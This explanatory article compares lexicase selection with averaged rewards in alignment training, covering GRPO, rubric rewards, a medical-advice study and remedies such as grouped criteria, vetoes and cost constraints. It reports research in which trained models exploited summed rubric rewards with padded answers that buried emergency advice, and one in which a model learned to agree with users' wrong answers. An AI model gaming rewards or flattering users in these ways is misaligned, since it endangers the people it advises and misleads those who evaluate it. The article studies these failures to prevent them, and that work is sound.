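# Selecting on individual test cases instead of averaged reward in alignment training

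## Averaged reward, and how selection on one case at a time works

Lexicase selection is a method for choosing which of several competing solutions to keep and copy. The computer scientist Lee Spector introduced it in 2012 in evolutionary computation, a branch of computer science that searches for programs, designs or neural networks through repeated variation and selection. Most selection methods first reduce a candidate's results to one number, usually its average over all the tests it took. Lexicase selection instead goes through the tests one at a time in random order, and at each test it keeps only the candidates with the best score.

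Case-by-case selection is relevant to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, because most alignment training adjusts a language model to raise the average score of its responses. That average can rise while an uncommon behaviour gets worse, and some uncommon behaviours matter for safety. For example, few users ask for help with a poison, and few conversations about a sore chest involve a heart attack. Researchers have tried case-by-case selection on evolved programs, image classifiers, reward models and prompts, so there is some evidence on whether it preserves rare abilities and what its drawbacks are.

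Here, a *test case* is one input or criterion on which a candidate gets its own score. In alignment, it may be a prompt, a checklist item, or a human judgement that one response is better than another. *Aggregation* means combining the scores on many test cases into a single number, usually by summing or averaging them.

### How a language model learns from reward

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the classic recipe in three steps. Developers first teach a text-predicting model to answer questions instead of merely continuing them. They then collect human comparisons between pairs of responses and use them to train a second network, the reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and puts out one number. Finally the language model writes responses to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes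 the language model's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. In symbols, training looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot|x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $x$ is a prompt from the collection $D$, $y$ is the model's response, $r$ is the reward, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and responses. The second term penalizes drift away from the model that training started with, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

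Rewards can come from sources other than a model of human preferences. In mathematics and programming, a checker can often verify the answer. For open questions, many developers now write a *rubric*, a checklist of criteria that a language model acting as judge applies to each response. Lambert reprints a ten-line rubric for a request to suggest five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibit. Some lines are strict, such as the requirement for exactly five artifacts, and others are looser, such as the one saying the language should stimulate curiosity. The judge checks the response against each line, and a formula combines the verdicts into one reward.

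Much of this training uses Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older algorithm, PPO, needs an extra network, typically about as large as the language model, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO does without it. For each prompt the model writes a group of responses (64 in the DeepSeekMath experiments), each response gets a reward, and the algorithm computes an *advantage* for response $i$:

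$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The update makes every token of a response more likely in future if the response's advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative. For example, if four responses earn 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7 on a rubric with ten equally weighted lines, the mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation is about 0.07, so the advantages are roughly +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. If the top response misses only the line requiring a warning about a dangerous drug interaction, while the bottom response includes the warning but misses three lines on style, the update makes the response without the warning more likely and the response with it less likely. This happens even though the algorithm is working as designed, because it receives only the four totals, which don't show which lines each response missed.

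GRPO does give extra weight to rare successes. If one response in 64 earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, dividing by the small standard deviation gives the lone success an advantage of about 7.9, compared with 1 for each success when half the group succeeds. Lambert discusses this as a bias and notes that the Dr. GRPO variant removes the division. But the amplification works only among responses to the same prompt, and only on their total rewards. If all 64 responses fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

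### Averaging over prompts, over criteria and over raters

The training objective itself averages over prompts. *Actor-Curator* (2026), a paper on choosing training problems, states the usual goal of such training as the expected reward over a fixed distribution of problems. Each kind of prompt therefore counts in proportion to how often it occurs. If one prompt in a hundred tests a certain safety behaviour, losing that behaviour entirely lowers the average reward by at most one percentage point. A gain of slightly more than one point on the other prompts offsets the loss.

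Some current training recipes split this average by domain. Lambert describes models whose developers first train separate experts for different domains and then train one final model to imitate all of them. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra had more than ten such experts and Kimi K3 had nine. This improves training for a neglected domain, which gets its own training run, but not for rare cases within a domain.

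Averaging over criteria happens inside the reward for a single response. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the standard form, a weighted sum:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \, s(c_k, x, y)$$

where $s$ is the score on criterion $c_k$ and $w_k$ its weight. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) calls this explicit aggregation and compares it with implicit aggregation, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one overall score. Most work since then has gone into writing better criteria, according to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), while the weighted sum has hardly changed.

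A summed reward doesn't show which criteria a response met. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) points out that different patterns of passes and failures can earn the same reward. With four criteria worth a point each, six different patterns earn two points. Weighting the criteria reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. One rubric-writing instruction that Lambert reprints defines an "essential" criterion as a critical fact or safety check whose omission invalidates the response, but caps its weight at 5. It lets optional points of style carry weights on the same scale of 1 to 5. A response that missed an essential criterion worth 5 points but met two optional ones worth 3 each would therefore outscore a response that did the reverse.

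The stated weights also do not fully determine how much each criterion counts. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied judges that give continuous scores, based on how much more probable the judge finds "yes" than "no" when asked whether a response meets a criterion. Judges are more decisive on some criteria than on others. They define a criterion's *reward gain* as the difference between its average score on responses that meet it and its average score on responses that do not. The criterion's effective weight is its stated weight multiplied by this gain, so a safety criterion counts for less if the judge is hesitant about it. With Mistral-7B as judge, the gains on one labelled dataset averaged about 22, with a standard deviation of about 9. A criterion one standard deviation above the average therefore had about two and a half times the influence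 of a criterion one standard deviation below it with the same stated weight.

When Fan and colleagues used the true labels to rescale every criterion to the same gain, the share of response groups that the reward ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because dividing by a small gain magnifies the noise in that criterion. Lexicase selection does not need a common scale, because it compares candidates on one criterion at a time and never adds scores from different criteria, but noise in each criterion still affects it.

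Developers average over raters when they train the reward model. The usual training loss for one comparison is $-\log \sigma(r(y_c) - r(y_r))$, where $y_c$ is the response the rater chose, $y_r$ the one the rater rejected, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which turns a difference in reward into a probability. Training minimises the average of this loss over all comparisons, whoever made them. Suppose nine of ten raters prefer a fluent answer to a clumsy one, and the tenth, the only doctor among them, prefers the clumsy one because the fluent one is dangerous. The best fit to those ten comparisons still scores the fluent answer higher by $\ln 9$, or about 2.2 units of reward, and the doctor's judgement only narrows the margin somewhat. Lambert lists this among the gaps between theory and practice, noting that low agreement between raters may hide differences of context that a preference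 model averages over without resolving.

### Two candidates and a thousand cases

The choice between two candidate models can change when their test results aren't averaged. For example, say models A and B each take 1,000 pass-or-fail tests, of which 990 are ordinary and 10 concern safety.

| | Ordinary cases passed (of 990) | Safety cases passed (of 10) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 10 | 0.910 |
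| B | 930 (the same 900 and 30 more) | 0 | 0.930 |

B has the higher average, so a method that selects by average will always keep B and discard the only candidate that passes any safety case.

Lexicase selection shuffles the 1,000 cases and goes through them in order until it reaches one that only one candidate passes, then picks that candidate. Both candidates pass 900 of the ordinary cases and fail another 60, so these 960 don't affect the choice. Of the remaining 40, B alone passes 30 and A alone passes 10. Each of the 40 is equally likely to come first among them, so the method picks A with probability 10/40, or 25%, and B with probability 75%.

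Lexicase selection gives A a share of the picks but gives safety no priority, because it doesn't use information about which cases concern safety. Each of the ten safety cases counts exactly as much as each of the thirty ordinary cases that favour B. If B passed all 990 ordinary cases, 90 cases would favour B and A's share would fall to 10%. Someone who knows which cases matter can do better for A with a weighted average, since giving each safety case more than three times the weight of an ordinary case puts A ahead of B outright. Lexicase selection is attractive when nobody knows beforehand which cases will be neglected, or when it would be a mistake to throw away B's thirty extra passes.

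### Parent selection, step by step

A 25% share matters only if the procedure makes many picks, as it does in evolutionary computation. The search holds a set of candidates at once, called a *population*, and proceeds in generations. In each generation, the search runs every candidate on the tests. *Parent selection* then chooses which candidates to copy, and random variation alters the copies, which form the next population. The same candidate can be a parent many times.

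The common method of parent selection is the tournament. It draws a few candidates at random, makes the one with the best aggregated score a parent, and repeats until there are enough parents. Suppose a population has 99 copies of B and a single A, and each tournament draws two candidates and can draw the same one twice. A then becomes a parent only when it is drawn both times, which happens once in 10,000 tournaments. Lexicase selection still picks A a quarter of the time. The copies of B have identical scores, so a safety case removes all 99 at once if it comes up before any of the thirty extra cases B passes.

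Geiger, Schweim and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Lexicase Selection*, counted 299 publications between 2012 and 2025 that used or analysed the method, 56 of them in 2025. The basic algorithm is short. One run of it yields one parent:

```
select_parent(population, cases):
    pool  = every candidate in the population
    order = the cases in a fresh random order
    for each case in order:
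        if pool holds only one candidate: stop
        best = the best score on this case within pool
        pool = the candidates in pool whose score equals best
    return a random member of pool
```

The name comes from *lexicographic* order, the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only between words that share the first. In the same way, a second case matters only between candidates that tie on the first. Reshuffling the cases before every pick keeps any one case from staying first for long. A candidate is *elite* on a case if it has the best score on that case within the current pool, so it can become elite once a stronger rival has dropped out on another case.

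### Five candidates and four cases

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with five candidates and four cases. The scores are errors, so lower is better. For comparison, the last column gives the selection probabilities under tournaments of two.

| Candidate | c1 | c2 | c3 | c4 | Elite on | Mean error | Lexicase | Tournament |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | c1, c3 | 1.75 | 0.167 | 0.28 |
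| p2 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 | c1, c3 | 1.75 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| p3 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 3 | c1, c2 | 2.25 | 0.333 | 0.12 |
| p4 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | c1 | 1.75 | 0 | 0.28 |
| p5 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 1 | c4 | 3.25 | 0.25 | 0.04 |

Each case has a one-in-four chance of coming first, so the lexicase probabilities follow from four situations.

If c4 comes first, p5 has the lowest error and wins at once. If c2 comes first, p3 wins at once. If c3 comes first, p1 and p2 remain, tied at 2. They also tie on c1, but p1 has the lower error on c2 and p2 has the lower error on c4, so each wins half the time.

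If c1 comes first, only p5 drops out, and the other four candidates go on to the next case. If that case is c2, p3 wins. If it is c4, p2 wins, because its error of 2 is the lowest once p5 is gone. If it is c3, only p1 and p2 remain again, and each has an even chance of winning. In this branch, p3 therefore wins a third of the time, p2 half the time and p1 a sixth of the time.

Adding up the branches gives selection probabilities of 1/8 + 1/24 = 1/6 for p1, 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/4 for p2, 1/4 + 1/12 = 1/3 for p3, 0 for p4, and 1/4 for p5.

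The last two rows are the most striking. Candidate p5 has by far the worst mean error but still gets a quarter of the picks, because it is the only candidate that does well on c4. In tournaments of two, it would win only when both entrants drawn were p5, which happens one time in 25. Candidate p4 ties for the best mean error but never becomes a parent. It has no bad results, but on every case except c1, another candidate still in the pool does better. In this literature, p5 is called a *specialist*, among the best on a few cases but poor on average, and p4 is called a *generalist*, good on average without standing out on any particular case.

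The method therefore protects any candidate that is best at something. A developer who hopes to preserve rare safety behaviour might welcome how it treats p5, but its treatment of p4 deserves as much attention, since a dependable all-rounder may be the model the developer wants to release. However, parent selection only determines which candidates the search continues to build on, and a developer can still use an average at the end to choose which candidate to release.

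### The general formula and Pareto-optimality

The branching argument works for any table of scores. La Cava, Helmuth and colleagues (2017), in *A probabilistic and multi-objective analysis of lexicase selection and ϵ-lexicase selection*, put it into a recursive formula. Let $N$ be the set of candidates still in the pool, $T$ the set of cases not yet used, $K_n$ the cases in $T$ on which candidate $n$ is elite, and $N_k$ the candidates that are elite on case $k$. Then the probability that $n$ becomes the parent is

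$$P(n \mid N, T) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } |N| = 1 \\ 1/|N| & \text{if } |T| = 0 \\ \dfrac{1}{|T|} \displaystyle\sum_{k \in K_n} P(n \mid N_k,\; T \setminus \{k\}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If only one candidate remains, it is selected. If several remain after every case has been used, each is equally likely to be selected. Otherwise, each unused case is equally likely to come next, and candidate $n$ remains only if it is elite on that case.

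When no two candidates have the same score on any case, the formula reduces to $|K_n|/|T|$, the fraction of cases on which $n$ is the best. When all candidates perform identically, each has the same chance of being selected. Geiger and colleagues note that computing the probabilities between these extremes is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known for large populations. The selection procedure takes more comparisons than a tournament, but it never has to evaluate the formula.

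La Cava and colleagues also proved what kind of candidate can become a parent under lexicase selection. One candidate *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every case and strictly better on at least one. A candidate that no other dominates is *Pareto-optimal*, and only Pareto-optimal candidates can become parents. This is because a dominator survives every filter that the candidate it dominates survives, so the dominated candidate is out by the time selection reaches a case where the dominator is strictly better. A parent must also have the best score in the whole population on at least one case, because selection keeps only the candidates with the best score on the first case in the shuffle.

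In the example with a thousand cases, suppose that variation produces a candidate C that passes both the 930 ordinary cases that B passes and the ten safety cases that A passes. C dominates both A and B, so lexicase selection now picks C every time, and A and B disappear. This is the intended outcome, and it depends on A surviving long enough for C to arise.

The converse does not hold. Candidate p4 meets both conditions, since it is Pareto-optimal (no other candidate matches it on every case) and shares the best error on c1, but its probability of selection is still zero. All five candidates in the table are Pareto-optimal, even with only four cases. La Cava and colleagues describe how, with the hundreds of cases common in practice, nearly every candidate is undominated, so methods that rely on dominance alone have little basis for choosing between them. Lexicase selection goes further than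 dominance by favouring candidates at the corners of the Pareto-optimal set, and a candidate that is a close second on every case has no chance of being selected.

### The principle of particularity

*Particularity* (Spector, Ding and Boldi, 2023) generalizes the idea behind the algorithm into a rule for designing adaptive systems: "honor all the things, and all the combinations of all the things." Under this rule, designers should take every particular challenge and every combination of challenges seriously, explore each as independently as possible, and avoid averaging over them.

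The most basic of several reasons to select on individual test cases is that the cases often differ in kind. An average makes sense when success on each case is about equally informative. In many problems, though, some cases call for a quite different approach from the rest, and nobody knows beforehand how many such groups there are or how large each one is. Spector's original illustration was a calculator program that has to add, subtract and multiply. Safety prompts mixed in with ordinary prompts also fit this description well.

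They also argue that averaging used to seem unavoidable because the popular optimisation methods could only use a single number. Lexicase selection and other methods for many objectives have loosened that constraint because they can use the separate scores directly. It has clearly loosened for evolutionary search, but less so for language models, because GRPO and related methods still need one reward per response.

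A designer could instead keep the average but give hard cases more weight. Implicit fitness sharing, a technique from evolutionary computation, does this by giving a case more weight when fewer candidates solve it. Spector and colleagues report that lexicase selection solved more problems than implicit fitness sharing in earlier comparisons. One explanation they offer is that weights apply to single cases, so they cannot reward a candidate for handling an unusual *combination* of cases. Lexicase selection can reward such a candidate because it shuffles the cases, and any subset may come first in some shuffle and determine which candidate becomes a parent.

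This last point is right in principle but weaker in practice than it sounds, because a given combination of cases rarely comes first when there are many cases. With four cases, a given pair comes first in one shuffle out of six. With a thousand, it comes first in one out of 499,500, and a given set of ten comes first in fewer than one out of 10²³. But a combination can take effect without coming first, because most cases do not separate the candidates in the pool, like the 960 uninformative cases in the earlier example. How much this helps depends on the population.

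Spector and colleagues also argue from biology, though more loosely. An organism reproduces if it overcomes the difficulties it meets in its life, and its average performance on difficulties it never meets is irrelevant. They take this as a sign that selection without averages can produce highly adapted systems. They concede that natural selection, unlike lexicase selection, does not always favor specialists over mediocre generalists, and that biologists are still working out when it does.

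The rule can also be too strict. When scores are real numbers, such as a judge's confidence to several decimal places, two candidates almost never tie, so the first case in the shuffle decides the selection alone and combinations of cases have no effect. *Epsilon-lexicase selection* addresses this by also keeping candidates whose score is within a small margin of the best. This can keep a generalist that the strict rule would eliminate. With a margin of one point in the five-candidate table, p4 survives c1 and c2, after which only p3 and p4 remain. It then wins because its error on c3 is three points lower than p3's. With the same order of cases, the strict rule selects p3.

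The hardest question for alignment is how far the benefits of particularity carry over to settings without a population, which Spector and colleagues leave open. Part of the case for particularity is that different candidates in a population can pursue different challenges at the same time. A can survive alongside B, so close attention to one test case does not come at the expense of the others. Reward training as Lambert describes it usually updates one model, which has to learn to handle every case itself. The group of responses that GRPO samples for each prompt is a little like a population, but the responses last for a single round of updates, and they all contribute to updates of the same weights.

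## Rubric-trained medical models: a summed reward that hid the critical criterion

When one model has to handle every case itself, a summed reward can make it worse at what matters most. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, from September 2026, measured this in medical advice. The researchers trained small language models on a rubric reward, then checked their answers against physician-written criteria not used in training. Rubric scores rose, while scores on the physicians' criteria fell by more than half.

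The models were Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, open models with about four and eight billion parameters. The medical prompts came with checklists of roughly 20 to 30 criteria each. For every response, a judge model gave each criterion $i$ a verdict $s_i$ of 1 or 0, and the reward was a normalised weighted sum:

$$R(x,y) = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i\, s_i(x,y)}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}\right)$$

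A negative weight $w_i$ marks a behaviour to avoid, and the clipping keeps the reward between 0 and 1. Training ran for 300 steps of GRPO, with 64 prompts per batch and eight responses per prompt. The main runs had no KL penalty to limit drift from the starting model. The researchers repeated each run with three random seeds.

They tracked two measures from HealthBench, a public benchmark of health conversations. *Rubric coverage* is the score on a checklist of criteria written for each question, like the checklists used in training. *Appropriateness* is the score on criteria that practising physicians agreed on, such as whether a referral to emergency care is clear or buried in text. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which was not the judge used in training, scored both.

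At the 4B size, training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. At 8B, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. A developer who watched only coverage, the figure published work usually reports, would have seen steady improvement. Most of the decline in appropriateness came early. In a repeat of the 4B runs, it had dropped from 55.8 to 35.9 by step 50.

The trained model wrote about four times as much as the untrained one. It replied to the message "My baby has a fever" with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was that the referral not be too wordy to notice. In another case, it didn't advise calling 911 until 2,165 characters into its reply.

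### Why easy criteria pay for a missed critical one

Let $p_i$ be the probability that the model meets criterion $i$. If all the weights are positive, the expected reward is $\sum_i w_i p_i / \sum_j w_j$, so raising $p_i$ by $\delta$ adds $\delta w_i / \sum_j w_j$, however hard criterion $i$ is to meet. A correct decision about whether a patient needs emergency care may carry the same weight as a reminder to drink water, but the decision takes clinical reasoning that a small model does not reliably have, while the reminder is very easy to produce. Training therefore favors reminders, and enough of them make up for a wrong decision, an effect called *compensation* between criteria.

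The researchers checked for this incentive before training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming a relevant item without analysing it added 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, less than the 1.1-point change from paraphrasing alone. Recommending a needless high-risk test added 0.3 points, because no criterion penalized it. An answer that omits the key recommendation but names one more relevant item therefore scores higher.

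The most obvious alternative explanation is answer length. Halving the response limit made answers 42% shorter, but appropriateness reached only 27.1. The summed reward still favoured the same content in the shorter answers.

The choice of evaluating judge doesn't explain the fall either, though it affects its size. GPT-5.6-luna, a judge from another model family, gave the untrained model 33.7 and the trained one 14.4, a loss of 19.3 points. A judge from the same family as the training judge recorded a loss of only 8.2 points, so a developer who evaluates with such a judge may underestimate the damage. Without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model's answer in 66% of the pairs it decided, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 94%. The researchers also checked DeepSeek-V4-Pro's verdicts against physicians' labels and found an agreement score of 0.62, compared with 0.65 for the average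 physician.

A KL penalty helped only when it was strong enough to stop most of the learning. With $\beta = 0.01$, appropriateness was 27.9. With $\beta = 0.04$, appropriateness recovered to 49.3, but coverage was 28.4, close to its starting value.

The training data did not cause the problem. The researchers also trained the model to imitate responses released with the same rubrics, each chosen as the best of six samples by rubric score. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, above the untrained model, although this training did more harm on tests outside medicine. Choosing the best of six responses by rubric score evidently does much less damage to appropriateness than optimising against a summed score for hundreds of steps.

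### Grouping criteria so that they must hold together

The remedy, called ProRubric, partitions each checklist into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical consultation. A group earns its weight only if the response meets every criterion in it. With $q_i = 1$ when the response complies with criterion $i$, and $I_k$ the set of criteria in group $k$, the reward becomes

$$\tilde R = \frac{\sum_k \tilde w_k \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k \tilde w_k}, \qquad \tilde w_k = \sum_{i \in I_k} |w_i|$$

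For a criterion with a negative weight, complying means avoiding the behaviour. If the model meets the criteria independently of each other, and group $k$ carries a share $v_k$ of the total weight, the incentive to improve on criterion $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial p_i}\,\mathbb{E}[\tilde R] = v_k \prod_{j \in I_k,\; j \neq i} p_j$$

Suppose three equally weighted criteria form a group with 30% of the total weight, and the model meets two of them 90% of the time and the third 20% of the time. Under the sum, each has a derivative of 0.1. Under grouping, the derivative for the hard criterion is 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.243, which is 4.5 times the derivative for each easy one (0.3 × 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.054). The drawback is that if a group contains two criteria the model rarely meets, all the derivatives in that group are small.

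Each group also has a *failure clause*, a sentence naming something that makes a response fail the group, whatever else it contains. One training prompt came from a person with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its 32 criteria became four groups: recognising the emergency, listing possible causes, describing the tests to expect, and communicating clearly. A response fails the first group if it presents the situation as non-urgent. A language model writes the groups and clauses once, before training, and the judge then returns one verdict per group.

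The table gives results for the 4B model. Every row except the first is a trained model.

| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Grouped, original wording, no failure clauses | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 33.5 | 36.9 |
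| Weighted sum plus one criterion on staying relevant | 33.7 | 34.2 |
| ProRubric plus the same criterion | 35.3 | 43.1 |

The row with the original wording is the clearest evidence against summing the criteria. It keeps the criteria word for word and changes only how they combine, which recovers 8.9 of the 28.1 lost points. The "all must hold" rule is probably not what matters, because giving partial credit within each group worked about as well (36.3), and so did asking the judge for one overall score. None of these rewards scores a criterion on its own and adds it to a total.

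Aggregation is only part of the problem. Adding one criterion to the plain sum, that the response should answer the question and stay in scope, recovered 8.2 points, almost as much as regrouping. The researchers do not count this as part of their method because the criterion is nearly the same as what the physicians' criteria check. The gain still suggests that the original checklists left out something important that no way of combining their criteria could fully supply.

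ProRubric remains 17 points below the untrained model on appropriateness. One reason is that the reward is still a sum *across* groups, so a response can fail the emergency group and make up the points elsewhere. Adding material also still raises the reward, and ProRubric's answers averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 for the untrained model. In the editing test, deleting the key recommendation lowered the score by 2.2 points under ProRubric, which is more than under the sum but still little for the most important sentence in the answer. Perhaps many of the edited answers had already failed the relevant group, so the deletion could not lower their score for that group any further.

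The harm also depends on the domain. On a separate set of general criteria, training on the summed reward lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. The medical checklists contain many items that a response can satisfy by mentioning something, which makes it especially easy to make up for failing the critical criterion.

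The study is evidence of harm from aggregation, but it does not test lexicase selection. Each run updated one model, with no population and no parent selection, and every reward in the comparison was a single number. Lexicase selection on the same checklists might not have prevented the collapse. If a long answer meets every criterion that a short one meets and a few more, it dominates the short one, and lexicase selection never picks a dominated candidate. The short answer's clarity would count only if clarity were a test case. Lexicase selection would help when the long answer misses a critical criterion that the short one meets. The short answer would then win whenever that criterion came up before any that favoured the long one.

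### Giving the rare cases more weight

The simplest remedy that keeps a single reward is to give rare or critical criteria more weight. A ProRubric experiment with the summed reward tripled the weight of criteria tagged as critical, about one in seven, removed the weight of formatting and duplicate criteria, and penalised needless tests. Appropriateness was 25.3, no better than before. Tripling a criterion's weight increases the loss from missing it, but meeting many easy criteria can still make up for that loss.

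Up-weighting whole examples has a better record. *Selective Generalization*, a 2025 project by Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice. Such training is known to make models behave badly on unrelated questions too. The aim was for the model to learn the narrow task, including the bad advice, without this wider damage. The team had only about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers with which to protect the model's general behaviour. Mixing these into the training data did not help. Giving them extra weight restored good behaviour on general questions, but the model learned the task less well.

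A KL penalty computed only on the 300 examples gave a better trade-off. The penalty keeps the model's output probabilities on those examples close to their values before training, so it can use more information than the single recorded answer for each. This was supervised fine-tuning, not reward training, but the difficulty of using scarce safety data is the same.

Someone using this remedy must know which behaviour is at risk and have examples close to it. In a second experiment, Azarbal and colleagues trained a small model on arithmetic dialogues in which the user's proposed answer was always correct, and the model learned to agree with wrong answers too. Examples of correcting users about capital cities did not stop this on the arithmetic problems, and only examples from the same kind of arithmetic did.

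### Weights that follow the neglected criteria

A designer who does not know which criterion will be neglected can let the weights adapt during training. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Focal Reward*, estimate how nearly satisfied each criterion is in the current group of responses, as a number $P_k$ from 0 to 1, with the better responses counting for more. They then change the weight $w_k$ to

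$$\tilde w_k = w_k\,(1 - P_k + \epsilon)^{\gamma}$$

and rescale the weights so that their total stays the same. The constant $\epsilon$ is small, and $\gamma$ is 2 by default. If two criteria start with equal weights and the group is at 0.9 on one and 0.3 on the other, the second ends up with about 49 times the weight of the first. The idea resembles implicit fitness sharing.

It shifted training toward hard criteria. For Qwen2.5-7B on general prompts, the pass rate on the criteria where the original model had done worst was 47.4%, compared with 39.2% under fixed weights. The pass rate on easy criteria barely changed, at 88.2% compared with 88.6%. Across three models, the average over six benchmarks was 1.4 to 2.5 points higher than with the best fixed weights.

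This method requires the least foresight of the remedies here, but the neglected behaviour must still appear in the rubric, and the judge must score it reliably. The weights depend on difficulty, not importance, so a trivial criterion that the model keeps failing gains weight just as a safety criterion would. A larger weight also has an effect only when the responses in a group differ on that criterion.

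### Vetoes

With a veto, high scores on other criteria cannot make up for failing a criterion the veto covers. In *V-Rubrics*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions about images, using rubrics in which some items are *pitfalls*, such as a common misreading of a chart. If the judge confirms that a response has fallen into a pitfall, the response loses its credit for the final answer and for every positive criterion. The model averaged 68.04 on four general and knowledge benchmarks when trained with the rubric reward, compared with 66.25 when trained with a reward for correct answers only. They did not test the veto separately, so its share of the gain is unknown.

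*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) ties the veto to essential criteria instead, setting the reward to zero if a response fails one of them outright or meets two or more only partly. *RUBAS* (2026), which concerns the safety of AI agents that use tools, is milder. Breaking a strict criterion gives one dimension of the rubric a penalty score, but the reward averages the dimensions, so good scores in the others can offset the penalty.

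Vetoes can make learning slow, because a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a prompt if a veto sets the reward of every response to zero. ProRubric with a single group comes close to giving every criterion a veto, and about two-thirds of its response groups earned identical rewards. Huang and colleagues' veto baseline averaged 3 to 5 points below the best fixed weights on all three models, as did a reward based on the lowest-scoring criterion. The latter is related to worst-group training, which minimises the loss on the group of examples where the model does worst. These averages measure general quality, though, and a developer might accept a score a few points lower to rule out a particular harm.

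A veto requires the designer to name the unacceptable failure beforehand and trust the judge to recognise it, since one false verdict removes the whole reward. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) instead uses a graph of how the criteria depend on each other to reduce the credit for any criterion whose prerequisites the response has not met. This is more graded than a veto, but it requires a separate graph for every prompt.

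### Maximising reward under a cost limit

Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, separates safety from helpfulness. One network, the reward model $r$, learns from human judgements of which response is more helpful, and another, the cost model $c$, from judgements of which is more harmful. Training then maximises the usual objective, average reward minus the KL penalty, subject to a limit $d$ on the average cost:

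$$\mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le d$$

The algorithm subtracts $\lambda\,(c - d)$ from the reward, where $c$ is the cost and $d$ is its limit, and raises the multiplier $\lambda$ while the average cost is above the limit. This is an advantage over a fixed weighted sum because extra helpfulness cannot compensate for exceeding the limit.

But the limit applies to an average, so safe responses to some prompts can still offset unsafe responses to others. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this "safety compensation". In its example, a cost above zero means an unsafe response, and a model answers one prompt with a cost of −10 and another with a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero although half its answers are unsafe. The same thing can happen in the earlier comparison of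 two candidates on a thousand cases. If a failed safety case has a cost of 1 and every other case has a cost of 0, candidate B fails all ten safety cases but has an average cost of 0.01, so it meets any limit above that.

Peng and colleagues replace the average cost with the average of $\max(c, 0)$, so a very safe answer counts as zero and cannot offset an unsafe one. Starting from Alpaca-7B, they trained a model whose responses the cost model rated safe 96.1% of the time, against 90.6% for Safe RLHF. Training used the same cost model, so GPT-4's ratings are more informative. GPT-4 rated 72.0% of the responses safe, against 51.2% for Safe RLHF. The change made many more responses safe but did not guarantee safety on every prompt.

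A later successor, *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), compares the new model's whole distribution of costs with that of a reference model. Ideally, the new model's cost would be no higher at any quantile, including the rare worst cases. Designers can also give the worst quantiles more weight. The paper reports safer responses than Safe RLHF with competitive helpfulness, including on a safety benchmark unlike the training data. However, training pushes a total above a threshold, and that total sums the reductions in cost across quantiles but ignores the increases. A large improvement on ordinary prompts could therefore satisfy the constraint while the worst cases got worse, unless the weights prevented it.

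*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) adds cost limits to GRPO, with a separate cost function and threshold for each behaviour. A low level of one harm therefore can't offset a high level of another, as long as the designer has listed both. The method estimates each violation from the average cost in a batch, which is noisy for rare behaviours. If one prompt in a hundred tests a behaviour, about half of batches of 64 prompts won't test it at all.

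Every version of this approach needs more preparation than a weighted sum, because someone has to decide what counts as harm, either collect judgements to train a cost model or write a cost function, and choose a limit or a reference model. The cost model also assigns no cost to harms it does not detect.

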